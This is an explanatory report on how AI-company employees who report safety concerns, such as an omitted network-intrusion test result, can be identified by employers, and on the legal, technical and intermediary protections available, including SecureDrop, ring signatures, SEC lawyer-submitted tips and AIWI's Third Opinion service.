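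This gap is hard to close. The Australian offence can apply to anyone, but it covers only information that a person obtained "directly or indirectly" because of the report. The colleague's memory of the meeting predates the report, so the offence doesn't cover it. If a compliance officer had shown her the allegation and asked who might have written it, her guess would come partly from the report and the offence might apply, though the officer would probably face greater legal risk than she would.

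A law forbidding employees to speculate about who reported would be hard to enforce against a conversation over lunch, and it could silence someone who wanted to tell a lawyer that the company had blamed the wrong person. An employer can at least tell managers not to discuss who reported, and limit how many people learn that there was a report.

### Is it illegal to look?

The European Union's directive has no separate article against trying to identify a reporter, though a search could still break its other rules. Intimidating people suspected of reporting might count as retaliation, and a search meant to scare people out of reporting might count as hindering them, but someone who quietly reads an access log does neither.

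In the United States, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating with the agency about a possible violation of securities law. The rule doesn't mention searches for a reporter's identity. HomeStreet's search became a problem because the bank pressured a suspect and had asked departing staff to give up any reward. An employer that only compared the allegation with a list of people who knew about it would have a better argument that it hadn't impeded anyone.

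The British regulators fined Jes Staley for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, a standard that applies to much of what a senior banker does, rather than for breaking a ban on searching for the author. This let them punish a search that he should have recognised as improper, but it leaves open whether a more careful executive could have looked for the author lawfully.

Banning searches for a reporter is difficult partly because a proper investigation involves many of the same questions. To find out why the test result is missing, the company has to ask who ran the test, who read the draft and who removed the result. The answers will identify all eight possible reporters. A ban would therefore have to depend on the purpose of the questions, and an employer can almost always name a legitimate one. An AI company could also say, perhaps truthfully, that it was looking for the source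 of a trade-secret leak.

An investigator of the omission doesn't need to know who visited the regulator's website or who uses an encrypted messaging app. A rule against searching for contact with the recipient would therefore leave the company free to investigate the allegation, but would remove the third of the three lists that the security team could combine. The company could still use the first two lists or a manager's memory.

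### Proving that the employer knew

An employee who claims retaliation usually has to prove that the employer at least suspected her of making the report. This is harder if she reported anonymously, because she will have tried to avoid leaving evidence that links her to the report, such as a signed letter.

In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), a US appeals court held that an employer breaks the law if it punishes a worker on suspicion of complaining to the workplace safety regulator, even if the employer is not certain. Other laws state the same principle explicitly. California's main whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, forbids retaliation because the employer "believes" that an employee disclosed information or may disclose it. Australia's Corporations Act covers an employer who "believes or suspects" that someone reported or could report.

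Under these laws, a company can't excuse itself by saying it was only two-thirds sure who made the report. The Californian and Australian laws also protect a colleague whom the employer wrongly suspects, because they depend on what the employer believed. The European Union's directive protects that colleague less clearly, because it mainly covers people who did report and certain people connected with them.

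Someone still has to prove that the manager suspected the engineer, and a manager who remembers her objection may never write it down. The company could give her a poor performance rating six months later and say that it never knew who had reported. Under Article 21 of the EU directive, if a reporter shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. That is a large advantage for her, but the employer could still try to show that it didn't know who made the report, and this defence is more believable the better she hid her identity.

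Even an open critic can struggle to prove the employer's motive. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI attributed her dismissal to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies, and said it had nothing to do with her concerns. They argue that almost nobody could prove that it was retaliation. OpenAI knew what she had said, but an anonymous reporter also has to prove that the employer suspected them of making the report.

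A company's own records may help her. If the security team searched for everyone who had opened the test file, its system probably logged that search. If investigators asked her to unlock her phone, as the researchers say OpenAI's investigators did, she can describe the request in court. An employer that relied on a guess would leave much less evidence than one that ran a formal inquiry.

To claim retaliation, she also has to prove that she made the report, at least under laws that protect only people who actually reported. A case number or a copy of the report, kept away from work devices, would prove it. But anyone who found that record could identify her, and using it as evidence would tell the employer that she was the reporter. It is hard to see how she could claim retaliation as the reporter and remain anonymous to the same employer.

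### When a court prints the name

Going to court creates another risk, because lawsuits are normally public. The US Tax Court has decided several times whether a whistleblower can remain anonymous in a case. These whistleblowers had reported unpaid tax to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and appealed to the court when the IRS refused to pay them the reward that the law offers.

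The U.S. Tax Court's *Whistleblower 14106-10W v. Commissioner of the IRS* (2011) granted anonymity to a former senior executive who had accused his old company of underpaying tax. The Journal of Accountancy's *Whistleblower allowed anonymity in Tax Court* (2012) explains that he lost his claim to a reward because the IRS had not acted on his information. The judges accepted that naming him could lead to professional stigma, retaliation and economic harm. They also thought the public had little interest in knowing who he was, since the case depended on a legal point unrelated to his identity.

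The court refused to seal the whole record but removed identifying details from it. This is a reasonable compromise as far as the public is concerned, but former colleagues could know which executives took part in the decisions the reporter described. Judge James Halpern agreed with the result but warned against granting anonymity automatically. He said Congress had chosen a public court for these disputes and could change that.

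Six years later Halpern wrote the opinion in the U.S. Tax Court's *Whistleblower 14377-16W v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2017), which refused anonymity to a retired accountant. He had found what he considered tax abuse by reading companies' public filings, and had brought 11 cases. He had no employer who could dismiss him, and Halpern thought his fears about business partners, politicians and his marriage were speculative. The court had granted anonymity in all five earlier cases on the question, where the whistleblowers were insiders or faced serious threats. Two of them had received death threats through the lawyers of the people they reported.

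Halpern might still have given the accountant the benefit of the doubt at that early stage, but he decided against it because he thought the public needed the names of "serial filers" to see how much court time they took up.

On appeal, the D.C. Circuit rejected that reasoning in *In re Sealed Case* (2019). If the court gave someone the same alias in all his cases, the public could learn how many he had brought without learning his name. The judges suggested an alias with a running total, such as "John Doe (51)". They told the Tax Court to decide again by weighing his interest in anonymity against the public's interest in open courts. Relevant factors include the risk of retaliation against him or innocent people, whether his opponent is a government or a private party, and whether anonymity would be unfair to that opponent.

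He lost again in *Whistleblower 14377-16W v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (U.S. Tax Court, 2021). He had admitted at a hearing that his consulting business had no clients and that any whistleblower might have the same social fears. Halpern also narrowed the reasoning of the 2011 ruling, holding that losing without a trial does not by itself entitle a whistleblower to anonymity. The courts' protection of his name up to then did not count for or against him.

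An insider like the engineer would have a stronger claim to anonymity than the accountant, since she has a job to lose, but the details that strengthen her claim also make her easier to recognise. A judge has to explain the decision, and Halpern, in assessing the accountant's fears, described his former profession, his family's business and several of his other complaints. A friend could probably recognise him from that description. In 2017 the U.S. Tax Court did take the precaution of calling every anonymous whistleblower "he", whatever their gender. In a team of eight with two women, the word "she" could rule out six people.

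Anonymity can also end later in a case. The 2017 opinion describes an earlier case in which the court let a whistleblower stay anonymous but warned that the balance might change as the case progressed. It adds that the IRS promises only its best efforts to protect a whistleblower's identity, and may have to reveal it if it needs the person as a witness. Some whistleblowers do stay unnamed to the end. The D.C. Circuit's *In re Sealed Case* (2025) is a detailed public ruling on the size of a tax reward, and it doesn't identify the whistleblower.

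The tax cases are unusually favourable to anonymity, partly because the opponent is the IRS, which already knows who the whistleblower is. Leaving the name out of the public record therefore does the agency little harm. If the engineer sued her employer for retaliation, a court might call her "Jane Doe" in its ruling, but the company would have to know who she was to defend its decision to dismiss her.

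### What protects AI staff in the United States

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States, so staff at AI companies depend mostly on state law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California's Labor Code section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for staff at the leading developers, most of which are based in California. The section forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company.

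Its main omission is conduct that is dangerous but legal. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical case much like the engineer's. A safety test shows that a new model could plan devastating cyberattacks, but the company releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test in public. An employee tells a government agency in confidence. Bullock and Arnold doubted that she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her, because it wasn't clear that the company had broken a law.

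California has since narrowed this gap with SB 53, an AI safety law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If leaving out the test result amounted to such a statement, the engineer would be reporting a violation, and section 1102.5 could protect her. Before reporting, she would have to judge whether the network-intrusion result was serious enough to concern a "catastrophic" risk.

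SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where the company broke no rule, but only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The engineer who ran the test would probably qualify. Someone on another team who noticed a gap in the published report might not, although they would be much harder to identify. The extra protection therefore goes mainly to the people the company would suspect first.

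Section 1102.5 doesn't cover reports to the press, and neither does the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets. According to LawAI, that immunity applies only when someone reveals the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals a secret about a lawful but dangerous model therefore isn't immune, even if she tells only the government.

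The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would fill part of this gap nationwide. As Bullock and Arnold describe it, the bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also protect reports of weak security that could let outsiders steal a model. The reporter would have to go to an appropriate official or use an internal channel, so reports to a newspaper wouldn't be protected. No employment contract could waive these rights, which matters because AI companies often use broad confidentiality agreements.

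The bill had not become law by 5 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it was still pending after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

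Two House members have also drafted a wider AI bill. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would add whistleblower protections but override state laws on model development for three years. If the override covered the rules in SB 53, the engineer could gain a federal ban on retaliation but lose the state rule that may make the omission illegal.

The protections Bullock and Arnold describe in Grassley's bill would apply once an employer retaliated. They would not stop the company from working out which of the eight went to the regulator.

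## What can a secure submission tool hide?

The law does little to stop the company from working out who reported, so the engineer may want to leave fewer traces. A secure submission tool hides where a message came from and stops outsiders from reading it. The best known is SecureDrop, free software that dozens of news organisations use, including ProPublica and *The New York Times*. The programmer Aaron Swartz developed the original version in 2012, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US non-profit, has run the project since 2013.

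### One message through SecureDrop

Suppose the engineer uses SecureDrop to tell a newspaper about the missing test result. The manual published by SecureDrop (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. She takes her own computer to a busy café that she doesn't normally visit and opens Tor Browser, which she needs to reach the newspaper's SecureDrop site. Tor hides her internet address from the newspaper.
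2. The site generates a random code name for her. She memorises it, because she will need it to log in again.
3. She types a message or uploads a file, and the newspaper's server encrypts it on arrival. The server records the time of her newest message, overwriting the previous time, but not her address or browser.
4. A journalist downloads the encrypted message to a special laptop and opens it in a compartment of the system that has no internet access. He sees a different, two-word alias for her, so he can't log in as her.
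5. She returns with her code name to read his reply, then deletes it.

In older versions of the tool, the journalist carried the file on a USB stick to a second computer that never went online. Newer versions use a single laptop, which is easier to use and automatically installs security updates that newsrooms might neglect on an offline machine. But a serious flaw in the software separating the laptop's compartments could let an attacker send files directly over the internet.

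If the engineer follows the steps, this is what others can see:

| Step | Her employer | Someone watching the café's network | The newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| She connects | Nothing | That a device is using Tor, and when | A visitor whose address Tor hides |
| She sends the message | Nothing | Roughly how much data she sends | The message, the file and the time |
| The journalist opens it | Nothing | Nothing | Everything in the file, including her name if the file's properties contain it |
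| She returns for a reply | Nothing | That a device is using Tor again | Another message under the same alias |
| The newspaper asks the company for comment | The allegation, which points to the eight | Nothing | The company's answer |

The employer's column would be very different if she used her work laptop. She could also reveal her identity before she connects. SecureDrop's list of possible attacks includes matching visits to a newspaper's instructions page with later Tor use and submissions. She should therefore avoid reading the instructions at work.

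Her own computer may keep traces as well. Tor Browser leaves signs that someone installed it, so the manual recommends Tails, an operating system that runs from a USB stick and leaves little behind. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* warns that if she writes down her code name, anyone who finds it can read replies she hasn't deleted and write to the journalist as her.

SecureDrop's designers were particularly worried about secret demands for records. In two US leak cases, the government obtained records for 20 Associated Press phone lines and a warrant for a Fox News reporter's Gmail account without the journalists' knowledge. Prosecutors then charged the alleged sources, although no journalist had named them. A newspaper keeps its SecureDrop server on its own premises, so anyone who wants the records has to demand them from the newspaper, which can challenge this in court.

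GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* describes MyPrivacyPolls Gray, a tool in development at Harvard that would deliver leaks to a journalist's email inbox and store nothing on its own servers. The journalist's email provider might still hold a copy.

The SecureDrop server is a weak point because it briefly handles messages before encrypting them. According to the *Threat Model*, written for an older version, an intruder who controlled the server could read messages and code names as they arrived. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement with end-to-end encryption, which would encrypt messages on the source's device so that the server never had the readable text. The July 2026 manual still describes encryption on the server.

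GlobaLeaks, a slightly older open-source system, also uses Tor, but large organisations and public bodies often run it for themselves. Italy's anti-corruption authority uses a variant, according to Berendt and Schiffner. GlobaLeaks' *Threat Model* explains that organisations can configure the software for different risks. A reporter therefore can't tell how well a site protects her just from knowing that it uses GlobaLeaks.

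Protection also depends on who runs the site. SecureDrop was designed on the assumption that the host wants to protect its sources, which is reasonable for a newspaper. An employer that runs a reporting site for its own staff may not want to protect them, and Schiffner and Berendt note that no neutral party is available to run it instead.

### When using the tool is a clue

Tor hides which sites someone visits, but a network's owner can usually see that they are using Tor. SecureDrop's manual warns that network logs may reveal this long afterwards.

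In December 2013 a Harvard student emailed bomb threats to the university to get out of an exam. He sent them through Tor, but from the campus wireless network. Investigators could tell the emails had come through Tor, and the university's records showed that he had used Tor in the hours before the emails arrived. He confessed when the FBI questioned him. Tor had hidden him among its users around the world, but the university only had to consider those on its own network.

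The engineer would face the same problem if she used Tor at the office. Suppose 20 of the company's 4,000 employees use Tor on its network for other reasons on the day of the report, and one reporter in five is careless enough to send a report that way. If exactly one of the eight appears in the Tor log, that person has an 88 per cent chance of being the source. If a fifth of all employees routinely used Tor at work, the company would learn nothing from the same log entry, and the chance would stay at 12.5 per cent.

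The company wouldn't necessarily know that the report came through Tor, but it could guess, since newspapers advertise their SecureDrop sites. The manual therefore tells sources to avoid both work and home networks. A source who uses a café's network is still one of few Tor users there, but her employer has no reason to have the café's log.

Some systems try to make a reporter's traffic look the same as everyone else's. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013) proposes AdLeaks, which puts code in online adverts. The code makes every reader's browser send a small encrypted message, but the reporter's browser sends an encrypted piece of the report instead. Even someone watching the whole network couldn't tell which readers were reporting anything.

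The Guardian added a secure messaging system to its news app in June 2025, based on CoverDrop, a design by researchers at the University of Cambridge. Every copy of the app regularly sends small dummy messages, and a real message to a journalist takes the place of a dummy. Someone watching the network therefore has to treat everyone with the app as a possible source, though most only read the news. Because the messages are small, the system is better suited to making first contact than to sending large files.

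An employer that manages the engineer's phone might still see that she has the app. This would be weak evidence if several of the eight had it, and stronger if she installed it the week before the report.

### What cleaning a file removes

If the engineer sends a document, its metadata may contain her name even though the connection doesn't reveal it. SecureDrop lets journalists remove metadata after they receive a file, but by then they may have seen her name. She can remove the metadata herself before sending the file, using a cleaning program such as the one in Tails.

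| A cleaner can usually remove | A cleaner usually leaves |
|---|---|
| The author's name and the company's name | Names and job titles in the text |
| Times of creation and editing | Dates in the text, and facts that only one draft contained |
| The location stored in a photograph | Whatever the photograph shows |
| The name of the program or camera | Watermarks and planted differences in wording |

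A printed copy of a document doesn't carry the file's metadata, but printing can add printer dots and an entry in a print log. Neither printing a file nor removing its metadata defeats a canary trap, such as the planted typing errors that the Ellsberg Award's *Are you a whistleblower?* describes. The safest place for a reporter to clean a file is her own computer, although copying it there may leave a record.

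Cleaning can also make a document harder to verify. For example, an email's hidden headers help a journalist check that it came from the company, but they also name the recipient. A journalist who gets only the text without headers may reasonably question whether an employee sent it.

### Proving employment without giving a name

A secure submission tool can use a ring signature, which proves that one member of a listed group signed a document without revealing which one. The other members don't have to agree to it or even know about it. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced ring signatures in 2001 in *How to Leak a Secret*.

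The method uses pairs of keys. Each employee has a public key, which defines a calculation that anyone can do forwards, and a private key, which lets only that employee do it backwards. In a simplified ring of three employees, a signature consists of three numbers, one for each. To check it, the journalist puts each number through the matching employee's calculation and adds the results. The total has to equal a target that depends on the document, say 100. The engineer can produce such a signature as follows:

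1. She picks random numbers for her two colleagues and puts them through their calculations, which give 37 and 21.
2. She works out that her own result has to be 42.
3. She uses her private key to find a number that gives 42.
4. She sends the document, the three names and the three numbers.

The journalist can check that the total is 100, so somebody must have used one of the three private keys. All three numbers look random, so he can't tell whose key it was. If anyone changes the document, the target changes and the signature fails.

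The real scheme replaces the addition with a cipher, *E*, because a simple sum would be easier to forge in a large ring. For three members, the condition is:

*E*ₖ(*y*₃ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₂ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*))) = *v*

The *y* values are the results of the three calculations, the key *k* comes from the document, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The equation starts from a random value *v* and has to return to it, hence the name "ring". Even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't work out which member signed.

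In practice, many employees have no public key. Programmers often publish one for signing code, but managers and lawyers rarely do. *Crypto-Book* (2014) addresses this problem by building privacy-preserving identities from social networks. It also describes Crypto-Drop, an addition to SecureDrop that lets a source sign a document as one of a group before submitting it. The journalist sees the group and checks the signature, but doesn't learn which member sent the document.

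Newer work tries to use evidence that employees already have. Trapp describes prototypes that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built in 2025 with Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers report collectively. The prototypes are meant to do the same thing as a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can show that someone is over 18 without revealing her date of birth.

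- **Network address.** The employee visits a verification site from the company network, through a connection that appears to go to an ordinary website. The site recognises the company's address and issues a signed token saying that an anonymous user was recently on its network.
- **Verified account.** Sites such as LinkedIn often check a user's work email. A browser extension proves that the site has done so, while hiding the name and full address. This also works for former employees who verified their email before leaving.
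- **Signed email.** The tool generates a random shopping list, which the employee emails from her work account to her personal one. The company's mail server automatically signs outgoing mail, so she can upload the email as proof that she controls a work account.

Each method has drawbacks. Small companies often have no recognisable block of network addresses, and visitors may use the same network as staff. The network method also requires the reporter to use her employer's network, despite the instruction in SecureDrop's manual never to do so. The disguise wouldn't help if the company recorded her screen.

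The company's mail system may keep a copy of the shopping list, even though the list looks harmless. If the company later got the list from the tool, it could search for the matching email. The uploaded email would also normally include her address, so she would have to trust the verification server not to keep it. The verified account seems safest against the employer, since she can verify it from home without sending anything through the company's systems.

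### One of 2,000, or one of eight?

Suppose the engineer signs her report as one of a ring of 2,000 employees, which includes all eight people who knew about the omission. The journalist learns that an employee wrote it, but not which one. The company, however, will look for ring members who knew about the omission. That leaves the same eight people as before, and would even if the ring had 20,000 members.

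The ring could even shorten the company's list. If she picked 2,000 names from a staff directory that left out three of the eight, and the newspaper published the signature, the company could rule out those three, reducing the anonymity set to five. A reporter who uses a ring therefore has to include everyone who might have known, which is hard if she isn't sure who they are.

A signature from a ring of 2,000 is also weak evidence for the allegation. It proves that the sender works for the company, but most of the 2,000 know nothing about the test. If she instead signed as one of the eight, the journalist would know that she was in a position to see the result. She would lose little anonymity towards the company, which already suspects those eight, but the journalist would have a list of eight names. The signature would also rule out the possibility that the report came from someone whom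 one of the eight had told.

Schiffner and Berendt ask whether SecureDrop could have protected Reality Winner, the National Security Agency contractor. They conclude that it would have hidden her contact with The Intercept, the clue that singled her out. But the agency would still have had six suspects, and Schiffner and Berendt think there were very likely other clues, such as timing. SecureDrop couldn't have hidden her search for the report or the creases in the copy that the outlet gave the agency.

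## How much protection does a lawyer or other intermediary give?

The engineer could send her report through an intermediary, meaning a lawyer, charity, journalist or other third party who passes it on and may know who made it. The regulator then deals with the intermediary and doesn't need her name. A lawyer can also warn her that the second paragraph of her report gives her away, which a submission tool can't do.

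An intermediary can also edit the report with more judgement than software can. Which details are risky depends on who saw what, and the engineer can explain that to a lawyer in confidence, including who the other seven are, who came to which meeting and who objected. He may then notice that including the director's comment narrows the possible authors from eight to four, and suggest leaving it out unless the regulator needs it.

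Intermediaries can vouch for a reporter too. If the engineer shows the lawyer her staff pass and a payslip, he can tell a journalist that his client works for the company and was in a position to see the test result. This is simpler than a ring signature, provided the journalist trusts the lawyer. But the lawyer has to word his statement carefully, because if a newspaper describes its source as someone who "worked on the test", that may rule out most of the eight.

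None of this adds anyone to the eight people the company would suspect.

### Reporting anonymously to the SEC

The SEC has detailed rules for reporting through a lawyer. Rule 21F-7, which FindLaw reproduces, allows anonymous reports on condition that a lawyer represents the reporter. Rule 21F-9, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), sets out the procedure. For the engineer it would work like this:

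1. She fills in Form TCR (short for "tip, complaint or referral"), signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer verifies her identity and reviews the form.
3. He submits her information online, by post or by fax. According to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program*, his details go in section B of the form, and section A stays blank.
4. He certifies that he has made these checks and that, as far as he knows, the information is true and complete. He also certifies that she has agreed, irrevocably, to let the SEC have the signed form if it is concerned that she knowingly lied. He must then hand it over within seven days of a request.
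5. He keeps the signed original.
6. If the SEC wins more than $1 million in sanctions, it publishes a notice, and she has 90 days to claim a reward. She has to put her name on the claim form.

Until she claims an award, the lawyer knows her name, the SEC knows the allegation and the lawyer's name, and the company knows whatever the SEC tells or asks it.

When it proposed these rules, the SEC (2010) said that the signed declaration and the identity check were meant to deter false reports. They partly answer the objection that nobody can hold an anonymous accuser to account, since a liar would know that her lawyer had her signature on file. The SEC can't demand the form over an honest mistake. But Rule 21F-9 doesn't mention a judge, so the SEC apparently decides for itself whether its concerns justify a request.

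The reward is a stronger reason for her to give up anonymity. It is 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, so she could receive $200,000 to $600,000 if the SEC collected $2 million. But she has to give her name when she claims, before the SEC has decided whether to pay her, and after that she depends on its duty to keep her name confidential. If she never claims and the SEC never demands the signed form, it has no name to reveal. Zuckerman Law notes that the tax authority's reward programme doesn't offer anonymous reporting.

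A reporter who contacts the SEC first and looks for a lawyer later can lose the reward. She normally has 30 days from her first contact to follow the formal procedure. The SEC must excuse a delay only if she complies within 30 days of learning about the requirements or hiring a lawyer, whichever comes first, and would otherwise clearly qualify.

### Which AI safety facts concern the SEC?

The SEC enforces securities law, which exists largely to protect investors. Misleading investors about a dangerous model could therefore fall under its authority, but the danger alone does not. The table shows roughly which concerns the SEC covers.

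| What someone reports | Is it within the SEC's remit? |
|---|---|
| The company told investors that its tests found nothing worrying, although one did | Probably, if the result would matter to an investor |
| The company told investors that its model weights were secure, although staff knew thieves could easily take them | Probably, for the same reason |
| The company threatened to sue staff if they reported a securities violation to the SEC | Yes, since Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding such reports |
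| The company left a result out of its public safety report, but told investors about it | Probably not |
| The company released a dangerous model and was open about the danger | No, unless it broke some other securities rule |

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helps AI company staff find support. Its *Contact Hub* has a broader list of possible SEC matters, which includes safety concerns that may interest federal regulators or law enforcement. This seems too broad, because a concern can be serious enough for the police without involving securities law. The list is more convincing where it includes restrictive employment agreements and large gaps between what a company says in public and what it knows.

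The engineer's report would therefore be stronger if she could point to a misleading statement to investors as well as the missing result. She may not know what the company told them, and asking the finance team would give others another clue to her identity. Her lawyer could look for public statements instead.

Even a report within the remit may not lead to charges or a reward. Debevoise says the SEC set up a unit in February 2025 to target fraud involving AI and other new technologies, but under its current leadership had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026. The agency awarded whistleblowers $60 million in its 2025 financial year, a steep decline from earlier years. The few who are rewarded may still receive a large sum. Bullock and Arnold report that over 444 people have received more than $2.2 billion since 2012, an average of about $5 million each.

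### OpenAI's exit agreements

A lawyer would protect someone reporting OpenAI's exit agreements much better than he could protect the engineer. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign extremely broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. According to Bullock and Arnold, people who refused would lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Signing would have barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

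Agreements like these could concern the SEC if they discourage people from contacting it. Debevoise says that Rule 21F-17 covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement to discourage such contact, but that the SEC has recently emphasized such cases less. Whether an agreement breaks the rule depends on its wording, including any exception for reports to the government.

The terms themselves do little to identify who reported them, because every departing employee who received the paperwork knew what it said, as did the staff who wrote it and handed it out. If 200 people had seen it, a report that only described the terms could have come from any of them, and the lawyer's job would be to avoid adding clues.

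The reporter's own copy would be the most obvious clue, since it might show a name, a leaving date and a number of shares. To avoid revealing these, the lawyer could quote only the clauses that appear in every copy, and the SEC could ask OpenAI for the rest.

### Lawyers, journalists and Third Opinion

An AI company employee who isn't sure whether to report can use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which puts a question to outside experts without telling them who asked. The table compares it with a lawyer and a journalist. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony.

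| Intermediary | Who learns the reporter's name | What protects it | What happens under a subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | The lawyer and often a few colleagues | Attorney–client privilege and a professional duty of secrecy | The lawyer can usually refuse to reveal the client's confidences, but the name is less clearly protected |
| Journalist | The journalist and often an editor, unless the source stays anonymous to them | A promise and, in many US states, a law protecting sources | The journalist can resist, but some courts may order disclosure and punish a refusal |
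| Third Opinion | Nobody, if the asker follows the instructions | AIWI doesn't ask for the name, and deletes the conversation | AIWI may have to hand over whatever it still holds |

Attorney–client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. US courts often treat the client's name as outside the privilege, unless disclosing it would reveal the confidence itself. A whistleblower's lawyer would have a good argument for this exception, because the company already knows the allegation and lacks only the name. But a judge would decide whether the exception applies, so the lawyer shouldn't promise that it will.

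Journalists' protection is weaker and varies more from place to place. Gold warns that journalists and public interest groups have only limited privileges, and that companies can bring expensive defamation suits to force them to name sources. She suggests communicating through a lawyer. If the engineer's lawyer dealt with the newspaper without identifying the engineer, a subpoena to the journalist could produce only the lawyer's name. The company would then have to overcome the lawyer's privilege as well.

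Not every support organisation can offer this privilege. Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, provides lawyers. The British charity Protect gives legal advice but isn't a law firm. AIWI warns that conversations with it about choosing an organisation are not privileged and could be disclosed in legal proceedings. The engineer should ask whether a conversation is privileged before describing her case.

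### Asking experts without saying who is asking

AIWI's *Third Opinion* page describes how the service works:

1. The asker submits a question over Tor, using the GlobaLeaks software, without any confidential information.
2. She receives login details and has to check back for replies, since AIWI stores no email address for her.
3. AIWI staff help her to refine the question and choose experts, usually in an anonymous call. She keeps her camera off and doesn't give her real name.
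4. Experts see the question only after accepting terms that forbid them to share it or to say that it came from Third Opinion.
5. AIWI relays the answers and any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

The process can take several weeks. It is meant only to help people judge whether their concern is justified, and it doesn't involve reporting anything to anyone.

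AIWI's worked example closely resembles the engineer's problem. An employee called Tom notices that his company doesn't publish the results of tests on its models, and asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" In the call, he and the staff replace this with broader questions about what a developer should consider when deciding whether to publish, when it might reasonably keep results private, and what leading developers have done in public.

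A question can be much vaguer than a report and still be useful. An expert can explain when it is acceptable to omit a worrying test result without knowing that anyone has omitted one. The engineer knows the facts, so she can apply the answer herself.

She could easily lose this advantage by asking too precise a question. If she asks whether a developer may omit a network-intrusion test in which the model completed 9 of 12 tasks, anyone who knows the result can narrow the possible askers to eight people. A more general question, about when a developer may omit a worrying result, could come from staff at any AI company. AIWI tells askers to consider whether "a knowledgeable team member" who read the question could identify its source. This is the right test, but she and AIWI's staff may not know enough to apply it.

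Other clues remain even if the question is general. Someone at AIWI might recognise her voice, so she may prefer to ask if they can communicate only in writing. An expert might remember the question when a newspaper reports a missing test result a month later. Experts may also use questions to inform their own research, although they mustn't reveal where the idea came from.

AI safety is a small field, and an independent expert may have friends at the asker's company. By default, AIWI doesn't tell askers who its experts are, but askers can refuse to have a question sent to anyone whose identity they don't know. Refusing is probably worthwhile, even if it means waiting longer or getting fewer answers.

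If she is still worried afterwards, AIWI offers to put her in touch with organisations that can give privileged advice. AIWI may then introduce the experts to those organisations, where the law allows, according to its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*. This would help a lawyer who doesn't understand network-intrusion tests, but it would also let an expert connect the general question with a real case. She should therefore agree only if the lawyer needs the help.

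### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A lawsuit can reach people who speak to an intermediary, as OpenAI showed in 2025. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or a competitor was behind their campaigns.

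The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that two recipients said their subpoenas covered contacts with former OpenAI employees. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that backed California's AI safety law SB 53, said OpenAI wanted his communications with former employees about the law. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog The Midas Project, made a similar claim.

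The subpoena to Encode doesn't mention former employees, but two of its nine requests would cover any confidential messages they had sent Encode on the subjects requested. One asks for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and the other asks for all those about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, published the requests, and Zvi's *OpenAI #15* transcribes them.

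Kwon said such wording is standard, and that lawyers on each side then negotiate, object and narrow what the recipient hands over. But a nonprofit that complied in full would have given OpenAI the names of sources, even if the company wasn't looking for them.

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, reports that the Midas Project's 50-page study, *The OpenAI Files*, drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Giving OpenAI what it requested would have revealed those conversations to the company.

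None of the accounts describes OpenAI obtaining a source's name this way. Calvin says Encode objected and refused to provide its private communications, and that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Johnston had avoided handing over everything when Field wrote her story. In August 2025, a judge said the court was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge then blocked further demands about Musk's offer to buy the company.

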